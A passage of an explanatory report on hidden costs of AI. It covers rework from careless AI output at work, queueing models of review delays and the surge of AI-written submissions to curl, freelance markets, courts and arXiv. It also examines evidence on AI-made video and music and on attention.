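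Other surveys give higher figures. In an international study covered in *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' flawed AI output. The 1.6 hours a week reported at JetBrains comes to about seven hours a month. ITPro mentions a study by Zapier, which sells automation software, that found employees spending four and a half hours a week fixing AI mistakes, presumably including mistakes in their own AI output. Because the definitions differ so much, the difference between 40% and 66% doesn't show that workslop has spread, but it does make the problem harder to dismiss as something BetterUp invented.

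Companies that pay outsiders to repair AI work could provide better evidence than memory, because invoices record what the repairs cost. Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* that demand for AI clean-up is rising on freelance marketplaces. But a firm that pays a freelancer $200 to fix a chatbot's draft may still have saved money if a human draft would have cost $500.

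### Work moved downstream at Microsoft

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, September 2026) gives a better idea of what recipients object to. The researchers interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed another 1,534. About 990 respondents answered an open question about good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them.

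Of these, 187 people, or 18.9%, described AI as shifting work to the people who receive its output instead of removing it. They had to verify claims, read through needlessly long text or redo things they could themselves have asked a chatbot to do. One objected to any co-worker who "makes me do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another had written a document, which a co-worker summarised with AI before asking the writer whether the summary was correct.

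The 18.9% doesn't measure how many employees lose time, because the researchers didn't ask about that directly. Some employees may have lost time but written about something else, and others may have called something bad practice without having suffered from it. The researchers also didn't measure any hours, and every respondent worked for one large technology company that sells AI tools and uses them routinely.

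In the same answers, 149 people described looking for signs that a person had reviewed the work, such as whether it contained stock phrases, or complained of output that plainly nobody had reviewed. Some said that after a colleague sent them slop, they were wary of everything else that colleague sent. A bad report can therefore take up more time than it takes to repair. A manager who used to accept an analyst's figures unchecked might, after one careless report, spend ten minutes checking each of his next 30. That would take her another five hours, even if all 30 were fine.

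Most respondents (630, or 63.6%) expected co-workers to read and verify AI-supported work before passing it on. A few were especially annoyed by labels asking the recipient to verify the contents, because these pass the sender's job to the recipient. But 50 people rejected the idea that AI use needs special disclosure, or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. One admitted dumping work into AI "because they tell me to".

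Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that teams agree on who checks what, and that senders attach a short summary of what the AI contributed, what they verified and what remains uncertain. This helps most when a document has many readers. If six people would each spend 20 minutes checking a report, having the sender check it once instead saves 100 minutes overall, provided that the readers trust the sender's check.

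### Why checking is hard to finish

Part of the burden is deciding when to stop checking. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) cites Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, who points out that people usually know when something they are making is done. A person checking a document doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so it is much less obvious when they are done.

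The office worker with the supplier report has found that page four contradicts page nine, but she still doesn't know whether page six is right. If her colleague had written the report himself, she could have asked which figures he was unsure of, but he never read it, so he doesn't know.

Surveys find that people save time with AI on average, so the evidence doesn't support Wilkins's conclusion that errors are wiping out its productivity gains in general. Feigh's account helps explain why the savings are smaller than a chatbot's speed would suggest. Checking AI's work can also be stressful as well as time-consuming. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) collected accounts from 121 software professionals in 26 countries and found that stress came from managing AI's work and remaining responsible for it, as well as from learning new tools. The study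 asked specifically for bad experiences, so it can't show how common these are.

An error that nobody catches can spread. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* describes mistakes that compound across teams and departments until an organisation's shared knowledge gets worse. For example, a wrong delivery time in a supplier report might end up in a production schedule, then in a promise to a customer. The surveys of workslop mostly miss the later rework, because the people doing it may not know that the error came from a chatbot.

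### How quicker tasks can make a longer queue

Rework can also delay people who had nothing to do with the original error. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models these delays using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In the model, tasks arrive at random times and wait for a human team, which either does each task by hand or reviews an AI draft. Most drafts need only the review, but sometimes an error gets past the reviewer and the team has to repair the damage later.

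The average wait before anyone starts on a task is

W = (λ × q) / (2 × C × (C − λ × m))

The letters stand for the following:

- W is the average wait, in hours.
- λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour.
- C is the team's capacity, meaning the hours of attention it can supply per hour.
- m is the average attention that a task needs, in hours, including any rework.
- q is the second moment, which is the average of the squares of those times.

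The term C − λ × m is the team's spare capacity. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit, so a small increase in work can overwhelm a busy office.

The second moment measures both how long tasks are and how much their lengths vary. Two one-hour tasks have an average of 1 and a second moment of 1. If one task takes no time and the other takes two hours, the average is still 1 but the second moment is 2. Long tasks have such a large effect on waiting because other tasks are more likely to arrive while the team is busy with a long one, and those tasks then wait longer.

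Suppose a team has a capacity of 1 and receives 0.8 tasks an hour. Done by hand, a task takes one hour on average, with a second moment of 1.25. The average wait is

(0.8 × 1.25) / (2 × 1 × (1 − 0.8)) = 2.5 hours

Now the team lets AI write the drafts. Each takes 0.3 hours to review, but 5% come back and need another ten hours of work. That means 95% of tasks take 0.3 hours and 5% take 10.3 hours:

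m = 0.3 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8 hours

q = 0.95 × 0.3² + 0.05 × 10.3² = 5.39

W = (0.8 × 5.39) / (2 × 1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8)) ≈ 6 hours

The team spends 20% less effort on the average task, but the average wait more than doubles. An employer who counts hours worked would see an improvement, even though customers wait longer for an answer.

The result depends heavily on how often drafts come back and how much work they then need, as these variations on the example show:

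| How the team works | Average effort per task | Second moment | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 hour | 1.25 | 2.5 hours |
| With AI; 5% of drafts need 10 hours of rework | 0.8 hours | 5.39 | 6.0 hours |
| With AI; 2% of drafts need 10 hours of rework | 0.5 hours | 2.21 | 1.5 hours |
| With AI; 25% of drafts need 2 hours of rework | 0.8 hours | 1.39 | 1.5 hours |

With ten-hour repairs, AI shortens the wait only if fewer than about 3% of drafts come back for repair. In the last row, a quarter of drafts go wrong and the average effort is the same 0.8 hours, yet the wait is shorter than with manual work because no single repair takes very long. The incidents in the BetterUp survey, at just under two hours each, seem closer to this case. The model's alarming result therefore depends on rare failures that take a long time to repair, and the workslop surveys provide little evidence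 of how common those are.

AI can also help an overloaded team keep up. In the original example, once slightly more than 0.94 tasks arrive per hour, the AI-assisted queue is shorter despite the ten-hour repairs. At one task per hour, the AI-assisted team can still catch up, but the manual team never does.

Bartolucci and Vivo then ask how carefully a sensible reviewer should check. Their reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance is above a threshold:

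threshold = θ / (κ × K)

Here θ is the value of the reviewer's time to everyone waiting, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss if an error gets through. A longer queue raises θ, and therefore the threshold. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error, which would have been checked before, now goes straight through. The reviewer is responding reasonably to the queue, since each extra minute she spends on one draft delays all the others, but she ends up checking less just when the drafts are getting worse.

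Managers can easily miss this lost time if they measure only one team. When another department does the ten-hour repairs, the first team records 0.3 hours per task and AI looks very successful. The only way to measure this externality of workslop is to follow a piece of work after its author has finished with it.

Bartolucci and Vivo used simulated data, so they have shown that the effect is possible but not how often it happens. They accept that outsourcing or giving work to junior staff could cause it too. Their basic model treats all tasks as equally suitable for AI, though a sensible team would do the riskiest ones by hand. It also assumes that a team that starts a ten-hour repair finishes it before doing anything else, but pausing the repair to clear a few short tasks would reduce the average wait.

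### METR's trials and newer models

In METR's trial of early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down by about a fifth, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR randomly decided whether the 16 developers could use AI on each task. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but METR later said that the developers' own guesses about AI's effect were wrong by an average of 40 percentage points. That error is a reason for caution about every survey in which people estimate their own hours, including surveys on workslop.

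In the follow-up that began in August 2025, however, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, although METR couldn't rule out zero effect for either group. The experiment lost the developers who refused to take part, and it also missed many tasks that AI would probably have sped up. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

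More recent evidence suggests much larger gains. METR (2026) used a language model to analyse 5,305 records of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across seven people, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public code for its Codex agent and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produces what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

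AI can increase people's output more than the value of their work. The 349 technical workers in METR's survey typically reported tripling their speed, but they put the increase in the value of their work at a median of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people now do things that weren't worth the trouble before. For example, someone might build an interactive dashboard for data that a plain table would have shown well enough, and a colleague may then have to read its code.

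None of these studies measures what happens to that colleague. If human reviewers gave every line the same attention as before, eight times as much code would take eight times as long to review. Companies can avoid this by letting AI do more of the checking or by having reviewers look less closely. The queueing model predicts that busy reviewers will look less closely.

Better models should mean fewer errors, but they also make it easier to send more work. In the queueing example, if the share of drafts that come back falls from 5% to 2%, the average wait falls from 6 hours to 1.5. If people then send 1.2 drafts an hour instead of 0.8, the wait rises to 3.3 hours, longer than when the team did everything by hand. However, the team would be finishing 50% more tasks, which it couldn't have kept up with without AI.

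## Institutions flooded with AI-written submissions

Courts, employers, scientific archives and volunteer software projects have to deal with whatever strangers send them. They now receive more because AI has made submissions much easier to write, and they can infer less about a sender from a well-written one. There is good evidence that employers on one freelance marketplace now learn less from written applications. In the courts, nobody has separated AI's effect from the effects of hardship and politics. Better AI doesn't necessarily help readers, since accurate submissions also take time to read. Most defences also turn away people with good reasons to write, including some who could never have taken part without AI.

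### What effort used to do

In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily stopped accepting them. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of courts, which can't temporarily stop accepting filings.

The effort of writing used to filter stories, legal complaints and bug reports, as it did office documents. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an act that takes effort is a useful signal about the sender if it is easier, or more worthwhile, for the people the reader is looking for than for everyone else.

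Suppose 100 people have a strong complaint against a company and 900 have a weak one. When a letter takes ten hours to write, all 100 people with strong complaints write, but only 100 of the others do. The complaints office gets 200 letters, and half are strong. If a chatbot cuts the work to five minutes, all 1,000 people write, and only one letter in ten is strong. An office with time for 200 letters now reads about 20 strong ones instead of 100. The office works the same hours, so most of the loss falls on the 80 or so people with strong complaints whose letters it doesn't read.

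AI also weakens other kinds of proof, such as a photographed receipt. Someone who receives workslop can complain to a colleague or a manager, but an office that receives submissions from strangers has to find another way to deter careless ones.

### A software project that got what it asked for

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine security flaws. During 2025 it received a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. The maintainers asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, a step that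 curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, described as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

A reward encourages people to submit reports that are unlikely to earn it. Suppose a careless reporter has one chance in 200 of earning $1,000. The expected reward is $5, which justifies two minutes with a chatbot but not two days of work. If the maintainers need an hour to check each report, they spend an average of 200 hours for every $1,000 they pay such reporters. Ending the bounty removed this incentive, but it also ended payments to skilled people who had been finding real flaws.

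Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports practically disappeared from March, although almost every report still involved AI. About 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood. Removing the cash reward may have helped, but maintainers of Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel told him they were seeing the same trend. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributes the improvement mainly to better tools.

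Accurate reports turned out to take more work than false ones. A maintainer can close a false report once she has shown that it is false, but for a true one she must patch the flaw, find out when it entered the code, and publicly warn users. By May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four or five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday Stenberg and his colleagues received 18, as many as they had once received in two months. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, writes that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his working hours.

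The maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg calls this possibly their best decision in a long while, because they could work on new features again and take time off. Anyone who found a serious flaw that month had to wait, and he doesn't know whether attackers benefited. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no new companies signed up as a result.

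In October curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including one of its worst in years, which a researcher at Anthropic had found with the company's AI scanner. The scanner's next batch, on 5 November, listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability. Many AI reports now concern combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

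Since 26 October, people have had to report all but the most serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders can help check and fix them. This excludes fewer people than a closed inbox does, but it gives attackers a little longer to exploit a flaw before users can install the fix.

At least some of this work is useful, unlike the hours lost to the invented flaws of 2025, because fixing real flaws makes billions of devices safer. But a handful of maintainers do the work, and Stenberg would like more of the companies that depend on curl to help pay for it.

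### Cover letters that no longer identify good workers

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happens to a signal when AI makes it easy to produce. They used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

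The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how well each was tailored to the job. If a worker had sent nearly the same text to another employer, the proposal got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

Even this small effort was informative, because the same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and workers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating once hired. Employers seemed to know this. The table shows how the market changed. "Better" means one standard deviation above average, and all the later figures except the number of applications come from after 26 March 2024.

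| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better reputation | $28 | $46 |

Proposals improved, but employers came to care less about them. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Proposals also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

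To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which each worker chooses a price and an amount of effort. The cost of effort is

cost = e² / (2 × exp(a))

Here e is effort and a is ability. The burden of the next unit of effort is e / exp(a), and a sensible worker adds effort until this equals what the next unit is worth to her. If effort is worth the same to two workers, one with an ability of 1 will put in about 2.7 times as much as one with an ability of 0. Employers can't see effort or ability, but they can see which proposal is better and infer that its author is probably more able.

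Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with no proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so they did worse when employers chose mainly on price. Employers could learn little about ability from workers' profiles, because visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

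The 19% and 14% are simulation results, not observed changes. The simulation treats proposals as worthless, but employers still gave them some weight in 2024. It also leaves out other effects of AI, such as making a weak programmer better at the job. A 90-word pitch for a small coding job is also very different from an application for a permanent post.

Employers in the simulation were very slightly better off, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Able workers with high costs lost the most, and employers hired them 24% less often.

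Employers seem to have defended themselves mainly by relying more on reputation, which shuts out good workers who haven't completed a job on the site. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening that AI can't game, or short trial hires. A trial is reasonable for a website repair, but someone who would have to leave a secure job for one may not apply.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

Federal courts in the United States can't refuse to hear cases as a group, and only Congress can add district judges. Between 2005 and 2022, people without lawyers filed about 23,000 civil suits a year, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy count 41,490 in 2025, or 16.8% of the total, compared with a long-run average of 11%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026, counting only to May.

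Each suit also produces more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, a case involving someone without a lawyer generated 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there were more cases, the total number of these entries per court was 158% above its earlier average. Entries in lawyers' cases rose too, from 18.2 per case to 22.5. Yet courts resolve cases without lawyers about as quickly as before, so judges and their staff are presumably working more or spending less time on each document.

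Some of the documents cite cases that don't exist. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, says in The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* that she recognises AI writing by its prose and sometimes by invented cases and quotations. A litigant can add a citation in a second, but the judge or the opposing lawyer has to look it up. If each citation takes five minutes to check, a complaint with 30 takes two and a half hours. Shah and Levy leave the frequency of invented citations to future work, but *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that complaints with signs of AI drafting contained markedly more citations than others, so there is more to check.

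How much AI contributed to the growth is disputed. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 1,600 complaints, including some written by lawyers. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. They also found that suits filed without lawyers had increased mostly in areas where a case depends largely on a clear written account, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in areas like patents.

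Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the simple cases are also the ones poorer people bring. Household debt was rising, and in 2025 the Trump administration cut back the federal agencies that used to sue on the public's behalf. The response also notes that the detector's benchmark didn't include legal text. Shah and Levy have a fair answer to the last point, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. Their answer to the other points is weaker, and they acknowledge that their study can't establish cause.

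In Cohen-Sasson's data, suits by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT to 6,423 after it, so about 35% of the later suits were above the earlier average. In the two categories he examined closely, 13.9% of complaints not written on a standard form showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting the share flagged before ChatGPT. If that share held for all suits, and none of the flagged ones would have been filed without AI, they would account for roughly 40% of the increase. Some of the rest may come from people who asked a chatbot for advice but wrote the complaint themselves, and no detector can identify those complaints.

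People who are sued also pay, because they may have to hire a lawyer to answer even a hopeless complaint. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, in which employment suits filed without a lawyer rose 49% in 2025.

Courts have few good defences. The federal filing fee is $405, about twice the typical fee in state courts, and raising it would deter a tenant with a good case and no savings sooner than a wealthy person with a frivolous one. Most district courts make lawyers certify whether they used AI, but this does little about filings from people without lawyers. Current guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that ban or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts, though many lower courts may already be overloaded.

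### Papers and the people who review them

arXiv is an online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper's quality. Volunteers moderate it. According to 404 Media, arXiv began limiting review articles and opinion pieces in computer science because AI had made papers without new results especially quick to write. It also requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. The endorsement works as an identity check, and it is hardest to get for a capable researcher who knows nobody in the field.

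In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that they didn't check what a chatbot wrote. After the ban, their new papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. The Decoder's examples of such evidence include invented references and chatbot remarks to the user left in the text. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

The rule is easy to enforce because a moderator can check whether a reference exists without judging the science. But that means it only catches carelessness, and an author who checks the references can still post a worthless paper. Invented references are still rare but increasing fast. A study of biomedical papers cited by The Next Web found that about 1 in 2,828 papers contained at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

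Reviewers can use AI as well, which shifts some of the burden back to authors, who may receive an opinion they could have gotten from a chatbot before submitting. Pangram also examined the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that, by Pangram's count, AI wrote 21% of them entirely and people wrote 43% without AI. Most of the rest were only lightly edited by AI. If the fully AI-written reviews were distributed at random, a paper with four reviews had about a 61% chance of getting at least one.

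Large AI conferences have set different rules for using AI in peer review, according to a survey in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). ICML 2025 and CVPR 2026 banned reviewers from using AI. ICLR 2026 allowed it but required reviewers to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. ICML 2026 had two policies, one prohibiting AI and one permitting limited help, such as with understanding a paper. AAAI 2026 commissioned AI reviews to supplement the human ones but left the decisions to people.

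A ban on reviewers using AI is hard to enforce, and it stops a conscientious reviewer from having AI correct her English. With official AI reviews, authors at least know which opinion came from a machine. But these reviews don't reduce the number of papers, and if authors learn what the machine rates highly, they may start writing to suit it.

### The people whom effort kept out

The difficulty of drafting a federal complaint was never a fair filter, because someone who has been cheated may lack the legal knowledge, time and good English it requires. A litigant named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, told Law360 Pulse, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that AI was a "game changer" for people without legal training. Cohen-Sasson found that plaintiffs whose complaints were flagged for AI use were more likely than others to be appearing in his data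 for the first time, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants are producing the flood.

In Cohen-Sasson's sample, courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. But plaintiffs without lawyers did badly long before chatbots, losing 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy's data are more encouraging. The number of these cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and the share that settled also rose slightly. A settlement can be small, but it usually means the plaintiff got something. If the extra suits were mostly junk, the share ending in settlement should have fallen.

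Georgetown Law therefore objects to calling these litigants a burden, and adds that companies also use AI to file debt-collection suits in bulk. Judge Bailey, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *The tool isn't the problem*, sees AI as the first chance in a lifetime to widen access to justice on a large scale, but warns that wider access means more work for the courts. The two views are compatible, since a well-founded suit can still take hours of a judge's time.

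The case for access is weaker in hiring. Galdin and Silbert mention research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton finding that help with writing résumés increased hires, so AI may well help some job seekers whose writing had held them back. But on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, employers paid more for proposals that engaged with the job, and showed no clear willingness to pay for good English and general professionalism. A programmer who reads the job post carefully is probably more likely to build what it asks for, whereas skill at drafting a complaint has little to do with whether a landlord kept a deposit illegally. Losing effort as a signal therefore does more damage in hiring than in court.

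Some institutions can ask submitters for evidence rather than signs of effort. Many of the AI-written reports that curl now receives include a short program meant to trigger the reported flaw, so a maintainer can run it and see whether the problem is real, regardless of who wrote the report or how good their English is. Judges have no such test for a complaint against a landlord, so someone still has to read it and hear both sides.

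## Attention and time spent on AI-made content and chatbots

The worker who looked up from her phone after forty minutes of flood videos may have suffered three different harms. AI may have filled her feed with clips that nobody would otherwise have made, she may have watched for longer than she wanted to, and the habit may weaken her ability to concentrate. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one. AI has certainly filled some feeds. Economists have measured unwanted use well, but only on social media before AI-made feeds existed. The evidence that phones reduce people's ability to concentrate is weak, and there is hardly any such evidence for AI.

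### How much of it people watch and hear

AI-generated music makes up a large share of uploads but little of what people listen to. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that the figure was 75,000 in April and 10,000 little more than a year before that. Yet these tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still holds, real people playing AI tracks account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

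The figure is low partly because Deezer detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and playlists. It also plans to let users exclude them from search. Other services may see more listening to AI tracks, since 97% of people in a survey that Deezer commissioned couldn't tell AI songs from a human one. Deezer licenses its detection tool to other companies, so it has a reason to publicise the problem. It isn't obvious that someone who enjoys a song without knowing AI made it has lost anything, although musicians may lose listeners.

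YouTube is a better guide to what happens when a platform recommends AI material. In late 2025 Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new account and looked at the first 500 short videos YouTube offered it. AI had generated 104 of them, about 21%. Kapwing also checked 15,000 of the world's most popular channels and found that 278 of them, under 2%, published nothing but AI slop. Together those 278 channels had about 63 billion views.

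A new account has no viewing history, so the 21% measures what YouTube shows new users, not regular viewers. Views are a poor measure of attention, because YouTube counts a view as soon as a short video starts to play. These numbers also don't show that AI made anyone watch for longer. If a fifth of the worker's forty minutes went on AI clips, those clips may have replaced eight minutes of clips that people had filmed.

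OpenAI's Sora app tested whether a feed made entirely by AI could hold people's attention. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 to compete for the viewers and advertising money that short videos attract on TikTok and its rivals, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. IBTimes UK reports more than three million downloads in November but only about 1.1 million in February. Daily users peaked at around a million soon after the launch and fell by more than half, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

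Boredom was one reason Sora closed, and computing power was another. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that the app used a lot of computing power at a time when OpenAI was short of it. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, or about $2 for each of its half a million daily users. Generating video can be expensive for a company even when users pay almost nothing. A YouTube channel has much better economics because it can show one clip to ten million people.

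Less is known about Vibes, the feed of AI videos that Meta launched in the same month. Social Media Today reports that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app tripled in a year, but adds that the launch of Vibes skews the comparison. The figure also doesn't measure how long people spent watching.

AI probably takes up more of people's time by choosing clips than by making them. According to Meta's *2026* (2026), better ranking raised views of ordinary feed and video posts on Facebook by 7% in the last quarter of 2025, and the time Americans spent on video there grew by a double-digit percentage over the year. Tech Brew reports that time spent on Instagram rose by a double-digit percentage in the second quarter of 2026, which Mark Zuckerberg credited to an improved AI algorithm. For someone who watches forty minutes a day, a 10% increase adds four minutes a day, or about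 24 hours a year.

Meta is not a neutral judge of its own algorithm, and use can grow from one year to the next for other reasons. More importantly, viewing time would also rise if the algorithm had simply become better at finding things people like.

### Time people would rather not have spent

To separate wanted from unwanted use, researchers need evidence of what people would choose if they could decide in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) provides such evidence from a 2020 experiment that tracked the time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

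The economists offered one randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the apps over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps today therefore makes people use them more later, which the economists call a habit.

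A second random group got a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People with perfect self-control would not need such a tool, so the drop means that some of the group's earlier use went against their own plans.

The 16% probably understates the problem, since people who don't foresee how tempted they will be set their limits too loosely. Allcott and colleagues therefore built a model in which temptation adds to the appeal of using an app now, and use now adds to the habit later. They estimated its parts from different pieces of the experiment:

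- The response to the $50 offer showed how much people cut back when an hour on the apps has a price.
- What remained of that response after the payments ended showed the strength of habit.
- The effect of the limits, together with what participants would pay for them and how well they predicted their own use, showed how strong temptation was and how much of it they foresaw.

The economists then removed temptation from the model and calculated that people would use the apps 31% less once their habits had adjusted.

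By that estimate, the worker would regret about 12 of her forty minutes and choose the other 28 again, so counting the whole session as a loss would overstate the loss about threefold. Regretted time differs from willingness to accept, because a person can demand a high price for giving up an app and still wish she used it less.

The 31% is an average for Americans who volunteered for a study of phone use in the first months of the pandemic. It depends on the model used to estimate it, whereas the 16% comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups. The 31% also doesn't measure use of generative AI. Applying it to AI videos assumes that they tempt people about as much as the content on Facebook and YouTube did in 2020.

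There is some reason to accept that assumption. CFG attributes the pull of feeds to two features that don't depend on who made the clips. Autoplay and endless scrolling remove natural stopping points. Good clips also turn up unpredictably, like wins on a slot machine, and psychologists have long found that irregular rewards build strong habits. AI could strengthen the effect by supplying endless new clips or tailoring them to each viewer, though Sora's short life suggests that novelty wears off.

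### Whether people are losing the ability to concentrate

In *Attention Span* (2023), the psychologist Gloria Mark reports that people at computers switched screens after an average of two and a half minutes in 2004, but after about 47 seconds in more recent studies. This large change in behaviour doesn't show that people have become less able to concentrate. Someone who gets three times as many messages will switch more often however well she can concentrate, and she might still be able to read for an hour in a quiet room.

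The best experiment on capacity for attention is about phones. For *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 iPhone users to install an app that blocked mobile internet for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online from a computer. Half had the block in the first two weeks and half in the second, so the researchers could compare people with and without it at the same time. Phone use fell from more than five hours a day to less than three.

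People did better on a computerised test of sustained attention after the block. Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement to reversing about ten years of age-related decline. Participants also reported better mental health and well-being, perhaps because they spent more time seeing other people, exercising and being outdoors.

In the trial, 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. This widely repeated figure is weak evidence, because 87.5% would have improved if each outcome had been a coin toss. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence, but it has limits. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Everyone also knew whether their phone was blocked, and people who had signed up hoping to feel better may have tried harder on the test.

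The result is encouraging as well as worrying, because if two weeks without mobile internet can improve attention, whatever phones had done to it was not permanent. The trial blocked everything from maps to email, so it can't show how much of the effect came from video feeds, and it gives no information about AI-made videos.

*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 71 studies with 98,299 participants, finds that people who use short video more do worse on measures of attention (a correlation of −0.38) and of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). The correlation for attention means that short-video use and attention scores share about 14% of their variation (0.38 squared), which is a lot by the standards of research on media use.

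But these are correlations, and combining 71 of them doesn't make them evidence of cause. People who find it hard to concentrate may prefer 20-second videos. Poor sleep or depression could lead to both more scrolling and worse attention. The way researchers measure use can also inflate the link. Many of the studies used questionnaires about compulsive viewing, with questions such as whether a person has tried and failed to cut down, and people who struggle to hold back impulses will score high on those. Short video may still affect attention, but the −0.38 doesn't measure the size of any damage it causes.

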